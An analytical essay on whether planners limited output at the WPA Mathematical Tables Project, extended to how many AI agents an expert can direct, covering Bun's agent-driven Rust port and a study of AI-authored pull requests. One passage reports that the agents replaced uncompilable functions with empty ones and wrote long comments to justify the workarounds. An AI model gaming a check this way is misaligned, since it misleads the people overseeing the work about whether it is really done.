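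Hiring a nurse would have been a fairly obvious remedy for Rhodes's lost days. It would have freed a trained mathematician for a large part of each day and cost much less than recruiting another one. If the managers thought that planning was holding up the tables, it is odd that they left a mathematician to do the nursing. Perhaps the relief agency's rules or the budget prevented them from hiring a nurse, or perhaps nobody thought the tables were urgent enough.

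In a 1989 passage that Roegel quotes, Salzer called Blanch "virtually the backbone of the project" and gave her most of the credit for both the quantity and the quality of its output. A tribute to a former colleague is bound to be generous, but Salzer had worked on the logarithm tables with her and thought that the quantity of work depended on her in particular.

### Why planners were scarce

It seems strange that the Project could be short of planners, since the Depression had left plenty of mathematicians without suitable work. Grier told Washington Technology that the people in charge of the Project had advanced degrees but no chance of a job in mathematics, because they were women, Jewish, black or disabled.

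A mathematician could have an advanced degree and still not know how to plan a table. The job required numerical analysis, the study of how to get accurate numbers from a limited amount of arithmetic. According to MacTutor, none of the mathematicians who joined in 1940 had any expertise in it. Blanch trained them with help from specialists at the British Association, though it is unclear how much they could help from across the Atlantic that year. She would therefore have had to spend time on each recruit before they could take over any of her work, and the busier she was, the harder that would have been.

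The Bureau, which supported the mathematicians, may also have lacked the funds for more than the dozen or so it already had. In that case, a supply of fully trained numerical analysts would not have helped.

Established scientists could have helped without joining the staff, but most did not. In the MAA article, Grier says that outside mathematicians did not answer Blanch's letters or her requests for reviews of the Project's mathematical analyses. Visitors asked her how the office prepared its computing plans, then went home and set up similar offices without ever crediting the Project. This account is hard to reconcile with the exchange of views that the Bureau described in 1945. The Bureau was writing a sales catalogue, and the war had improved the office's reputation by then, so Grier's account is probably more accurate for the early years. The lack of replies added to the planners' work.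 When nobody outside would review an analysis, only the few mathematicians in the office, including whoever had written it, could check it.

Cornelius Lanczos, a Hungarian physicist who had been Einstein's assistant in 1928 and 1929, was the great exception. On Einstein's recommendation, he spent a year at the Project as its scientist in residence. He joined the Planning Committee and organised seminars on computation and applied mathematics. He was well suited to the work. NIST's *Iteration Method for the Solution of the Eigenvalue Problem* says that by the time he joined the Bureau's new institute in Los Angeles after the war, he had been very successful at devising algorithms and knew the difficulties of computing on desk calculators.

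Lanczos's one year on the committee added less than a tenth to its working hours. His teaching may have mattered more, since it could make the other planners better at their jobs and relieve Blanch of some of the training. The Project held lunchtime seminars, and many contributors to the *Handbook of Mathematical Functions*, a standard 1964 reference book, learned their skills there and on the computing floor. NIST credits Lanczos with winning the group more respect but does not mention any effect on the number of tables.

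The training eventually produced a skilled group. Blanch said of the smaller wartime office, "At that time we knew how to do things." John von Neumann used the Project to test linear programming, a new method for finding the best plan under fixed limits, and argued that its mathematicians would be hard to replace.

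## When too few planners limit an office

A planner can be hard to replace even if they don't limit the office's output. A resource is a bottleneck if more of it would raise output while more of the others would not.

Pin-making is a simpler example of how one step can limit output. Babbage (1835), in *On the Economy of Machinery and Manufactures*, lists the time each step takes in making a pound of English pins. Fixing the heads takes 4 hours and putting the pins into paper takes 2.13 hours. No other step takes more than 22 minutes. A workshop with one worker at each step can make at most one pound every 4 hours, because fixing the heads is the bottleneck. With a second person fixing heads, that step would take 2 hours a pound, and papering would become the bottleneck.

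The man who tins the pins earns six shillings a day, more than anyone else in the workshop. Every pin has to go through his hands, but he spends only about six minutes on each pound of pins. The workshop could not do without him, but it would gain nothing by hiring a second tinner. Similarly, Salzer's description of Blanch as the backbone of the Project suggests that the office would have produced much less without her, but a second person like her might still have added very little.

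Nor do the planners' long evenings show that they were the bottleneck, since the computers may never have run out of sheets.

### Twelve mathematicians and 450 computers

In the MAA article, Grier reports that the Project had 450 human computers and 12 mathematicians, or 37.5 computers per planner. NIST gives 450 as the size of the whole staff, including Blanch. If that total also included the other mathematicians, there were at most 438 computers, and the ratio falls only slightly, to 36.5.

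The number of people who were really planning matters more. Roegel lists seven technical staff for the first two logarithm volumes: Blanch, Frederick King, Milton Abramowitz, Jack Laderman, William Kaufman, Matilda Persily and Jacob Miller. The last two volumes add William Horenstein, Rhodes and Salzer, which makes ten. With 450 computers, there were about 64 per planner if seven people planned, and 45 if ten did.

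These higher ratios are probably misleading. The lists include only contributors to one set of books, and they omit Lowan, who described the interpolation methods in the introduction. They would also omit any mathematician who was busy with another table. The Project published its tables of arc tan x and of probability functions only a year later, so some of the 450 computers must have been working on those. Dividing 450 by seven therefore compares all the computers with only part of the planning staff. Twelve is the better figure, although it is approximate because the size of the office kept changing.

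The date of the peak is also uncertain. Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, puts it in the Second World War, when the computers were producing tables for the war effort. By then the office was also doing thousands of special computations for wartime agencies, as Grier writes in Akera and Aspray. Twelve planners might have coped easily with 450 people working on a few enormous tables but been overwhelmed if those people were working on hundreds of small jobs.

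### A model of the office

The model below is this reference's own, and it is crude. It needs six quantities:

- P planners and C computers, who each work h hours a week
- p, the planning time for one job, in hours
- q, the hours of work that the computers put into one job
- s, the checking time, in planner hours for each hour that a computer works

Each job takes p hours of planning and sq hours of checking, so it uses p + sq planner hours. The planners have hP hours a week between them and can deal with at most hP/(p + sq) jobs. The computers have hC hours a week and can deal with at most hC/q. The smaller of these numbers is what the office can finish:

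jobs per week = min[ hP/(p + sq), hC/q ]

The planners are the bottleneck when their number is the smaller one:

hP/(p + sq) < hC/q

The hours h cancel, and rearranging gives

C/P > q/(p + sq)

The right-hand side, which equals 1/(p/q + s), is the largest number of computers that one planner can keep busy. A longer table spreads the same planning time over more computing, so p/q shrinks and the limit rises towards 1/s. If checking takes one planner hour for every hundred computer hours, a planner can never keep more than 100 computers busy, however long the table is. To raise that limit, the office has to reduce the planner time spent on checking per computer hour. The differencing test did this by giving most of the checking to people who could subtract.

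At the New York ratio of 37.5 computers per planner, each hour of a computer's work gets 96 seconds of planner time. If planning and checking that work together take longer, the planners are the bottleneck.

### Two invented jobs

The figures for the two jobs below do not come from the Project's records. The first job is a large table that takes one planner a year to plan. The second is a small commission, such as a set of values for one engineer.

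| | Large table | Small commission |
|---|---|---|
| Planning time, p | 2,000 hours | 100 hours |
| Computer time, q | 200,000 hours | 1,000 hours |
| Checking time, s | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Planner hours for the whole job, p + sq | 4,000 | 120 |
| Planner time per computer hour | 72 seconds | 432 seconds |
| Computers that one planner can keep busy | 50 | 8.3 |
| Computers that 12 planners can keep busy | 600 | 100 |

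If everyone worked 40 hours a week, 450 computers would finish a large table about every 11 weeks. The 12 planners would need only 360 of their 480 hours each week, so the computers would limit output and a thirteenth planner would not increase it.

This result is not very secure, even within the model, which assumes 36 seconds of checking for each computer hour and 2,000 hours of planning. The planners would become the bottleneck if checking took more than 60 seconds or planning took more than about 3,300 hours. The result also depends on the number of planners. Nine would be just enough for 450 computers, so the ten people named on the logarithm volumes could have managed, but seven could have kept only 350 busy.

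On small commissions, the planners are the bottleneck. Twelve planners would plan four commissions a week, which would occupy only 100 of the 450 computers. Keeping all 450 busy would take 54 planners. According to NIST, the office's real wartime jobs included LORAN tables for air navigation, ballistics tables, and calculations of how best to clear minefields by bombing. Some of these may have been too long to belong in the right-hand column.

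A sensible manager would mix the two kinds of work. The U.S. Naval Observatory did something similar in the 1890s, when it had the same people compute almanacs, which was seasonal work, and process observations, so that they had enough to do all year. With the figures above, the New York office could take about 1.2 commissions a week and still finish a large table every 12 weeks, with everybody fully occupied. One more commission a week would take 120 planner hours away from the large tables. Those hours would have produced 6,000 hours of work for the computers, but the commission needs only 1,000, so 125 computers would have no work that week.

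Babbage advised pin-makers to hire workers in multiples of ten, because making a pin took ten people and he assumed, for simplicity, that every step took the same time. A pin factory can settle on a ratio like this because it makes the same thing every day, but a computing office would need a different ratio for each table.

The ratio also depends on how fast the computers work. Suppose the WPA had given everyone a desk calculator and tripled their speed. A large table would then take about 67,000 computer hours, but it would still take 4,000 planner hours because the planning and the number of results to check would be the same. The planners could handle only one table every eight weeks or so, so output would rise by only a third and 250 computers would be idle.

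Babbage expected a change of this kind. He thought that once a calculating engine had replaced the people who did the additions, planning would become the part worth improving, and mathematicians would look for better ways to convert formulas into numbers.

### Queues, training and unequal planners

The model uses weekly averages, but real work arrives unevenly. In the simplest textbook model of a queue, one person answers requests that arrive at random and vary at random in length. If that person is busy for a share r of the time, the average wait is r/(1 − r) times the length of an average request. The wait is therefore three times that length when a planner is busy 75 per cent of the time, as in the large-table example, and 19 times when the planner is busy 95 per cent of the time. If an average request takes 20 minutes to answer, the average wait rises from one hour to more than six.

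Planners can therefore cause delays well before they reach the limit in the formula. The delays reduce output only if the people waiting have nothing else to do. For a large table, a supervisor can easily avoid this by handing out other sheets from the same pile, but small commissions don't have spare sheets to hand out.

The model also leaves out the time Blanch had to spend training recruits, so the fair test for a bottleneck is how much one more *trained* planner would add to output.

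Some demands on planners, such as Rhodes's nursing, also depend on how many computers there are, whatever job they are doing. If each of the 450 computers needed only 15 minutes of a planner's time a week for illness, quarrels and questions, that would take about 112 hours, nearly all of the 120 hours the 12 planners had to spare on large tables.

Planning time falls with practice, but the model uses the same p for every table. Babbage thought that the leading mathematicians on de Prony's tables would need less skill and labour if they did such a job again. In an extreme case, the last two logarithm volumes in New York, the planners needed only one new instruction for about 100,000 entries.

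The most doubtful assumption is that all the planners are interchangeable. Suppose that half of the planning for each large table, or 1,000 hours, required Blanch herself. Working 40 hours a week, she would finish her part of one table every 25 weeks, while the computers could finish a table every 11 weeks. She would be the bottleneck, and several of the other mathematicians would be short of work. If only 200 hours of each table depended on her, she would need just 18 hours a week and would not delay anyone. She would be essential in both cases. Which case is closer to the truth depends on how much of her work the others could have done, which Salzer's tribute does not cover.

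### De Prony's staff

The office that made the French tables of the 1790s had far more planners for its size. De Prony described three groups of staff in *Baron De Prony's Description of the Construction of Mathematical Tables*, his 1824 talk to the Academy of Sciences. Four or five eminent mathematicians worked out the formulas. Seven or eight skilled calculators turned the formulas into numbers and filled in the top line of each sheet. Then 70 or 80 people filled in the other 99 lines by addition and subtraction, each person doing 900 to 1,000 of these operations a day. Babbage gives almost the same numbers, with five or six people in the first group and 60 to 80 in the third.

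The New York planners did the work of both of de Prony's skilled groups, so they should be compared with the two groups combined. Together, those groups had 11 to 13 planners, with five to seven computers per planner, compared with 37.5 in New York.

De Prony may have misremembered or exaggerated the numbers. Roegel (2011), in *The great logarithmic and trigonometric tables of the French Cadastre*, points out that de Prony spoke of 60 or 80 computers in 1801 and of 150 to 200 in 1832. The astronomer Lalande, writing while the work was under way, counted 15. Roegel went through the pay lists and thinks there were never more than 20 or 25. Everyone named in the manuscripts is also on those lists, so a large group of unrecorded workers is unlikely.

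The speed of the work also suggests a smaller staff. Roegel assumes that each person produced 100 correct values a day. The office needed about 400,000 values and computed each of them twice, which comes to 8,000 days of work for one person. Sixteen people could have done that in 500 days and eighty in 100, but the work lasted from 1793 until about the middle of 1796. If Roegel is right, the figure of about ninety workers that Grier gives in Akera and Aspray is several times too high.

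A pay list from the end of 1795 shows five mathematicians and 18 computers and verifiers assigned to the tables, or 3.6 computers and verifiers per mathematician. Most of the work was finished by then, so the ratio may have been different earlier. But on any of these counts except that of 1832, de Prony had between a tenth and a fifth as many computers per planner as New York, or even fewer.

This is probably because the skilled calculators had a great deal of calculating to do themselves. Checking is a less likely explanation, since according to Babbage they could verify the results without repeating the work, or even looking at all of it. De Prony estimated that at most 1 per cent of the numbers came from formulas and the rest from routine addition. If a number from a formula took twenty times as long as one from addition, the skilled staff would have needed about one hour for every five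 hours of routine work, so each of them could have kept at most five people busy.

But de Prony may have had more mathematicians than he needed. In May 1794 the Committee of Public Safety, which then governed France, ordered the survey office to speed up its work by adding eight computers to the division that made the tables. In January 1795 the government set up a group of eight correctors to check printed pages faster. Neither measure brought in any eminent mathematicians. By the end of 1795, four of the nine mathematicians on the pay list were working on an astronomical almanac instead. Officials evidently thought that more computers and correctors would help and that they could spare mathematicians for other work, though they may have misjudged what was holding up the project.

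The methods also became quicker to reuse. When a minister asked for a shorter, portable version of the tables, de Prony had it computed afresh, because copying from the large volumes would have introduced mistakes. He says his staff finished it in nine days, computing everything twice. His counts of his workers were loose, so the nine days may be optimistic too. But if the story is even roughly true, planning the second set of tables must have taken very little time.

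France never printed the large tables in full. The printer, Firmin Didot, had set about 400 plates when the project stopped, partly because of the terms of his contract and partly because the government's paper money had collapsed. By then, another mathematician or twenty more computers would only have produced more manuscript.

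## Whether planning limited this project

The New York office did publish its tables, so the dates of its books give some idea of its pace. The 1945 circular of the National Bureau of Standards lists 22 books by the Project from 1939 to 1944, two of them for the War Department. The table below counts volumes of one title from the same year as one job, because they mostly share a plan.

| Year | Books | Separate jobs | Pages of tables | Short papers in journals |
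|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 3 | 3 | 1,020 | 2 |
| 1940 | 3 | 2 | 944 | 2 |
| 1941 | 7 | 4 | 2,566 | 2 |
| 1942 | 3 | 3 | 698 | 4 |
| 1943 | 4 | 4 | 1,372 | 9 |
| 1944 | 2 | 2 | 957 | 7 |

The number of pages varies almost fourfold from year to year, while the number of jobs stays between two and four. This pattern would result if a dozen mathematicians could get about three tables a year ready for the press and the page count depended on the length of each table. In 1941 the natural logarithms supplied 2,009 of the pages from a few simple schemes, and without them that year would have had the fewest pages of any year on the list. But the list covers only six years, books came out some time after the computers had finished with them, and the office may only have had the money to print three or four titles a year.

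The circular also explains most of the disagreement over how many volumes the Project produced. Grier's figure of 28 matches a list of main tables that Roegel takes from him, which runs to 1949 and contains only books. The figure of 37 appears in a short history of NIST's later *Handbook of Mathematical Functions* and refers to the Bureau's numbered series up to 1946. By 1945 that series had reached MT32, but only 16 of the 32 items were books by the Project. MT15 was a treatise by Chester Snow, who worked at the Bureau, and MT18 to MT32 were reprints of journal articles, two of them only two pages long. The series also left out the four books that Columbia University Press had published by then. So 37 is probably the number the series had reached in 1946, although the circular lists only the first 32 items. The figure of 28 is therefore better for judging the pace of work.

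### An office with little reason to hurry

Roegel attributes the pace to the office's purpose, which was to keep people busy. The WPA decided how many computers there would be, and the planners had to find enough arithmetic for them. A long table of a simple function suits this purpose because it takes a lot of labour and little planning. American army codebreakers found the same after the war, when they had a large staff left over from their work on the Japanese army. NSA quotes one of them, Solomon Kullback, who recalled computing a table of binomial values partly as "a means of keeping people busy". That table was also published as a handbook.

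The Project's table of reciprocals, which gives 1/n for about 100,000 whole numbers, is a good test of whether planning limited output. C. C. Kiess, a scientist at the National Bureau of Standards, began a manuscript of the table in December 1934, and the Project received it in March 1940. According to the Bureau, the Project recomputed all the values, checked them against the manuscript, and published the book in 1943. The planners had very little to do, because the function is simple and Kiess's manuscript provided the independent check that they usually had to find for themselves. A shortage of planners therefore can't easily explain why the book took about three years. It may have waited for a free group of computers or for a printer, or perhaps nobody needed it urgently.

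We can also estimate how long the logarithm volumes should have taken. Producing the entries took about 200,000 additions and subtractions. Six rounds of differencing, on the 20-place values and again on the rounded ones, would have added up to 1.8 million subtractions. The sums of ten and the comparison with Thompson's table add perhaps 600,000 more steps. That makes 2.6 million in all, or 5.2 million if the office did everything twice. De Prony claimed that his computers managed 900 to 1,000 such steps a day. At only 200 a day, which allows time for copying, 5.2 million steps would take one person 26,000 days, or 450 people about 12 weeks.

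At that rate the office could have finished about 17 such volumes a year, but it never published more than seven books in a year. The computers may have been slower than this, most functions take more arithmetic per entry than logarithms do, and some of the computers' work never appeared in a book. Even so, the computing floor probably had a good deal of slack. Some of it may have come from computers waiting for worksheets, but there would also have been slack if nobody pushed for speed.

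Two more planners would have given the computers more varied work. The extra planners would have got the tables out sooner only if somebody had wanted that, and it is hard to find anyone before the war who had both the wish and the authority to speed up the work.

### Pencils instead of calculators

Communications of the ACM calls the Project a "make-work" scheme, and the WPA's preference for pencils over desk calculators is a good argument for the label.

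Extra planners could not have made anyone add faster. They could have looked for methods with fewer steps, but such methods would have left the WPA with less work to hand out. If managers had believed that slow arithmetic was holding up important tables, they would have had a strong reason to buy calculators, at least for the best workers. They did not buy them, which suggests that they were not trying very hard to increase output.

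Slow pencil work could also have hidden a shortage of planners. In the model, tripling the computers' speed raised output by only a third before the planners ran out of time. If the WPA had handed out several hundred calculators in 1940, the office might soon have found that it needed more mathematicians.

### Few customers before the war

Special commissions use far more planning per hour of computing than large tables do, so they would have exposed a shortage of planning sooner. Lowan tried to promote the Project as a computing office for the whole country, but NIST judges him only moderately successful. The stigma of relief work probably made this harder.

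The project did have some customers. According to MAA, the physicists Hans Bethe of Cornell and Philip Morse of MIT brought it problems and recommended it to colleagues, and the Princeton mathematician Oswald Veblen took an active interest. Bethe is listed with Blanch and Lowan on a 1941 paper about temperature and density inside the Sun, which the Bureau's circular lists as a set of tables for models of stars.

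Before the war, an extra planner would probably not have found many commissions waiting. A well-known planner like Lanczos might have brought in customers, but most mathematicians with reputations stayed away. The relief label reduced both the supply of planners and the demand for their work, so it is hard to say which shortage mattered more.

### Printers, paper and introductions

The war made paper scarce. Roegel examined a copy of the fourth logarithm volume in which the printer had dealt with the problem by mixing two kinds of paper, one darker than the other. A printed note in the copy attributes this to a wartime shortage. The office could also avoid some typesetting by using photo-offset, which reproduces finished pages photographically. The review *Recent Mathematical Tables* (1943) mentions that the printer used this method for the Project's tables for physicists, and it does not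 mention any delay.

Printing may have held up other volumes, and more planners would not have increased the supply of paper. But a table could be delayed just before it reached the printer, at a stage where another mathematician would have helped a great deal. The National Bureau of Standards' *Projects and Publications of the National Applied Mathematics Laboratories* (1948), which describes every job in the office at the end of 1947, lists four tables that had complete manuscripts but no finished introductions.

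One of the four tables lists sines and cosines for every hundredth of a degree. The Bureau estimated that one person could complete it in 100 days at most, yet its project number dates it to fiscal year 1943, which ended that June. The arithmetic could hardly have delayed it for four years. All the tables had the Bureau's lowest priority, so the mathematicians were probably busy with more urgent work, and with more mathematicians the Bureau could have done both.

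This is the most direct evidence of a planning delay, but it comes from the smaller office of 1947. The same office had other delays that planners could do nothing about. Clinton National Laboratories, a nuclear research centre, had commissioned calculations on how gamma rays eject electrons from atoms. The planners had prepared the procedure and were waiting for the customer to decide how much it wanted computed. Talks with customers over the size of two other commissions delayed those as well.

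### What changed in March 1943

The end of WPA funding was nearly an experiment, because most of the computers left while many of the mathematicians stayed. Six of the ten people named on the logarithm volumes still managed jobs at the office in late 1947. Output should have dropped sharply after March 1943 if the computers had been the bottleneck, and held up fairly well if the planners had been.

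Nobody seems to have published a clear figure for the size of the new staff. Blanch called it "a much smaller group" in the interview that MacTutor quotes. Some of the computers went to the Navy's Hydrographic Office, according to NSA. About 25 people moved to Washington in 1948, but the move came five years later and did not include the whole staff. Those who stayed in 1943 had much better equipment, including IBM punched-card machines.

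The office also took on different work as Lowan looked for paid war jobs to keep it open. It became a general computing contractor for the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the agency that ran much of America's wartime science. Some of the results were on subjects the office had already covered. Blanch remembered that material from its files was flown to Los Alamos, where physicists were designing the atomic bomb.

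Some of the war work was easy to plan. A 358-page book for the War Department, dated 25 March 1943, multiplies the sines and cosines of 801 angles by every whole number up to 100. A computer could build each series by repeatedly adding the same number, so one simple worksheet could have produced about 160,000 entries. Other jobs needed more mathematics. For V. K. LaMer, a professor at Columbia, the office calculated how small particles scatter light, which helped to find the best droplet size for the insecticide DDT. LaMer used some of the figures in a wartime report, but the book was one of the four still waiting for an introduction in 1947. Lists of published books therefore understate what the office did during the war.

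Measured by pages, the output of books barely fell at first. The average was about 1,310 pages a year from 1939 to 1942 and 1,160 in 1943 and 1944. This is weak support for the planning explanation, because relief workers must have done much of the arithmetic for the 1943 books. The table of reciprocals had been in the office since 1940, and the War Department's book came out in the month the relief funding ended. By Roegel's list, the office published only five main volumes in the three years from 1945 to 1947, compared with four a year from 1939 to 1942.

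By contrast, the mathematicians' own papers increased from six in 1939 to 1941 to sixteen in 1943 and 1944. Salzer alone wrote six of the sixteen. Many of them contain short tables of coefficients for interpolation or integration, which take a lot of mathematical work and little computing. With fewer computers to supervise, the planners may have had more time for research. That would fit Rhodes's recollection of nursing by day and doing mathematics in the evening, but wartime demand for numerical methods could also explain the increase.

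A fairer comparison uses two tables of the same size. In 1943 the Project published a table of the Bessel functions J₀ and J₁ for complex numbers. It gives about 76,000 values to 10 decimal places, in steps of 0.01 along 19 rays from zero. The office also planned a table of Y₀ and Y₁, which solve the same equations, with the same rays, steps and number of decimals. The National Bureau of Standards gave this second job a fiscal year 1943 number. At the end of 1947 the final manuscript was ready, but the staff had checked only about 40 per cent of it.

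The Y functions contain an extra logarithmic term, but the planners could presumably have reused much of the first plan, so the second table should have needed less new planning. Yet it was still unfinished after more than four years without the relief workers. This suggests that several hundred human computers had been useful, particularly for checking. But this is only one pair of tables, and by then the office was giving priority to outside commissions.

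Comparing output before and after 1943 cannot isolate the effect of the number of computers, because the work and the machines also changed. By 1948 Blanch was writing a paper for an IBM forum on how to take differences with an accounting machine, so a machine could do some of the checking that subtracters had once done. After 1943 the planners had five years of practice, the office had probably kept its ablest computers, and it had unfinished volumes from the relief years to publish.

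The 1947 job list gives some idea of how a large staff would have strained the planners on commissions. Seven mathematicians together managed nearly all of the 31 jobs, and Milton Abramowitz had a part in nine. In six months the office finished six commissions and none of its 14 tables. About two-thirds of the jobs were estimated to take one person 1,000 days or less. A staff of 450 would finish a 1,000-day job in just over two days. Untrained people with pencils might have needed ten times as long, or about a month. Twelve planners could manage a new plan every month, but hardly one every two days.

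### Range, commissions and the number of entries

The planners were indispensable, since nobody else in the office could choose a method or write a worksheet for a new function. That does not show that they limited output, because Babbage's tinner was also indispensable and did not limit the output of pins.

A shortage of planners probably limited the range of functions. The office completed two to four jobs a year, regardless of how many pages it printed. Nine of its 16 books up to 1942 cover powers, exponentials, logarithms, or trigonometric functions and their close relatives, which are among the easiest functions to plan. Most of the harder functions came later, and several of them had to wait for a mathematician. The WPA's need for long, steady work also favoured easy functions, so the shortage is probably not the whole explanation.

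Before the war, a lack of customers seems more likely than planning to have limited special commissions. Once the military and its contractors began sending in problems, the planners' time probably mattered more, because each problem needed its own method and gave the computers relatively little to do.

Planning probably did not limit the total number of entries. Whenever the computers needed work, a planner could give them another long table of a simple function, as with the logarithms and the War Department's sines. Calculators or a firm deadline would have increased the total more than another mathematician would. The planners may well have chosen such tables because they had no time to plan anything harder. In that case, the lack of planning time limited the variety of the tables, and a thirteenth planner would have made them more interesting without necessarily adding entries.

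Records from the computing floor could still overturn this judgement. The most useful would be time sheets that separate hours of calculation from hours spent waiting for worksheets, though dated worksheets would be almost as useful. Planning was the bottleneck if computers regularly sat idle and started on new worksheets the day a planner finished them, but not if worksheets were ready weeks before computers started on them.

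Some published lists would help separate computing delays from printing delays. Roegel says that the *Announcement of the project for the computation of mathematical tables* (1941) lists which tables the office had published, finished computing, started or was considering, and that the historian Raymond Archibald surveyed its progress again at the end of 1942. Blanch's papers, which Beth notes are at the Charles Babbage Institute, may contain something closer to a daily record. The Bureau set up its formal system for tracking jobs only in 1947, so there may never have been a similar list of jobs for the relief years. The WPA presumably recorded its workers' hours to pay them, but attendance sheets would not show whether they had work to do.

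## How many AI agents an expert can direct and check

In the model of the New York office, tripling the human computers' speed was enough to make the planners the bottleneck. A research group that uses AI agents can increase its capacity for routine work far more, because it can start another agent in a minute, run it all night and stop paying for it in the morning. The people who decide what the agents should do and judge the results take years to train. The first premise in comparing the two kinds of office is therefore that experts' capacity to specify and judge work limits output once routine work is cheap.

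Suppose experts spend a fifth of a project's time specifying the work and judging the results. Even if agents did everything else instantly, the project would finish at most five times faster, by Amdahl's law. Experts can spend less time judging if a good mechanical check replaces some of their judgement, or if the organisation decides to judge less. Money or computing power may also limit output before expert time does. Testing whether expert time is the limit requires evidence on how much of it agents' work still takes. In the evidence from 2026, that amount varies a great deal with how easily a machine can check the result.

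### A port with a million checks

Bun is a program for running and packaging JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and many of Bun's crashes came from mistakes in doing this. In May 2026 he had AI agents translate Bun into Rust, whose compiler rejects many such mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner 2026) describes how he did it. The agents were copies of Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, which had bought Bun five months earlier. Sumner therefore had a reason to present the result favorably, although he is frank about what went wrong.

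The Zig code had 535,496 lines, not counting comments, in 1,448 files. Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how each pattern in the Zig code should look in Rust, and Claude wrote the answers up as a guide. Agents then worked out when the program should release the memory for each data structure and recorded this in a second document. Sumner read both documents and tried the method on three files before starting on the rest.

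The agents worked in about 50 workflows over 11 days. Each workflow was a loop in which one agent made a change, two others looked for faults in it, and a fourth applied the corrections. At the peak, 16 of these loops ran at once, with 64 agents, half of them reviewers.

The reviewing agents saw only the change itself and had instructions to assume it was wrong. They caught real bugs, including one that would have made the program release the same memory twice. But copies of one model may well miss the same bugs, just as Blanch's computers tended to make the same mistakes. Bun's test suite was a better check. It is a collection of small programs that each run part of Bun and compare the result with the expected one. On one version of Linux, the suite made 1,386,826 such comparisons. The team had written it in TypeScript, a variant of JavaScript, so it ran on the Rust version unchanged. It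 was also independent of the translation, and so served roughly the same purpose for the port as Thompson's logarithms had for the Project.

The suite's results also determined what the agents did next. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that writing the Rust code took about two days and fixing compiler errors took about 12 hours. Getting the tests to pass took most of the remaining time. Two days after the first full run, the number of failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23. Each failure produced an error message that a workflow could pass to an agent, so Sumner did not have to find the faults himself.

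A failed test does not show whether the program or the test is wrong, so somebody has to decide which to change. One test fed Bun a file with 25,000 levels of nesting and expected an error. The Rust version used less memory at each level and read the file without trouble, so the test failed because the program had improved.

The agents also found ways to satisfy a check without doing the work. When Sumner asked them to get every part of the program to compile, they substituted empty functions for some that would not compile, and wrote long comments to justify their workarounds. He added a rule telling the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of explanation, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Like the planners' limit on sixth differences, the rule needed an expert's time only once and then covered every file. But Sumner had to notice the problem first,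 and he checked that the tests were really running before he merged the code.

Nineteen known faults still got through. In one, a line that looked almost identical in the two languages ran in every version of the Zig program but was left out of the released version of the Rust one. The line still ran in the test versions, so the tests passed. Sumner says the team has fixed all 19. The Rust code is now in wide use. Willison (2026) searched an installed copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and found the names of 563 Rust source files in it.

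Sumner thinks the port would have taken three engineers who knew the code about a year, or some 6,000 hours of work. He monitored the agents for "most of those 11 days" and doesn't say how many hours that took, but 11 days contain only 264 hours. By his estimate, then, each of his hours replaced more than 20 hours of engineering. His estimate may be too high, and the count leaves out the work he and his colleagues did after the merge, which included 11 rounds of security review.

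A second expert would probably not have sped things up much at any point in the 11 days. Most of the delays Sumner describes came from the computer. The agents interfered with one another's files, the disk was too slow, and the machine crashed several times when it ran out of space. The tokens, the units in which AI companies charge for text, would have cost about $165,000 at list prices.

Few jobs are as easy to specify as the new version of Bun, because the old program already defined what it should do. Kiess's manuscript of reciprocals had similarly given the Project the answers it should get.

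### Pull requests at a software company

Most software changes have no finished program to compare them with. Programmers usually submit each change as a pull request, a proposal that a colleague reads before the change becomes part of the shared code. Tests run too, but the colleague is supposed to judge whether the change is a good idea and whether others can maintain it.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the chief technology officer asked the staff to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company paid for the tools and set no limit on their use.

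The staff reached the target in the tenth month. Among the 564 developers who were active for at least three months, the average rose from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. When He and colleagues compared each developer only with colleagues in the same month, they attributed part of this rise, an increase of about 1.46 times, to AI. The pull requests also got longer, so developers were not simply splitting the same work into smaller pieces. By the end, the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored. Spending on the main tool had reached $856 per developer per month, which is small compared with an engineer's salary.

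The company had also grown, so the total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |
| Pull requests merged | 91% | 85% |

Because the total had tripled, these percentages imply that the number of pull requests that no human reviewed grew about ninefold. The number with a written human comment grew by about two-thirds, close to the growth in the number of reviewers. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the change, but the number he or she approved without commenting doubled.

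This is what one would expect if careful review depended almost entirely on the number of reviewers. The waiting times favour that explanation over another possible one, that the AI tools had already raised the obvious points and left the humans with nothing to add. Among pull requests that got written human comments, the slowest tenth took at least 63 hours from first commit to merge before the surge, 114 hours at the worst point and 73 hours in 2026. AI-authored changes also spent about 20 per cent longer in human review than other changes of the same size by the same person. A queue was evidently forming, and the company responded by letting more of the work bypass it.

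The paper's title is right about careful review, at least at this company, but that does not mean that review limited output. The company merged nearly three times as much code as before because it no longer required a human to look at all of it. Expert judgement can limit output only where the organisation refuses to count work that no expert has judged. Blanch would not send a table to the printer until she was satisfied with it, so her judgement could limit the project's output.

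The evidence doesn't show clearly whether it lost anything by this. If the missing reviews had been catching serious faults, developers should have had to undo more changes later, but the share of pull requests that reversed earlier ones stayed flat. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-authored change with a bug fix than with a new feature. The merge rate fell by six points, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat, but it is a poor measure of quality once the standard for merging has changed. Together these measures are evidence against a sudden collapse in quality but little more, because none of them would detect code that works today but that nobody will understand in two years.

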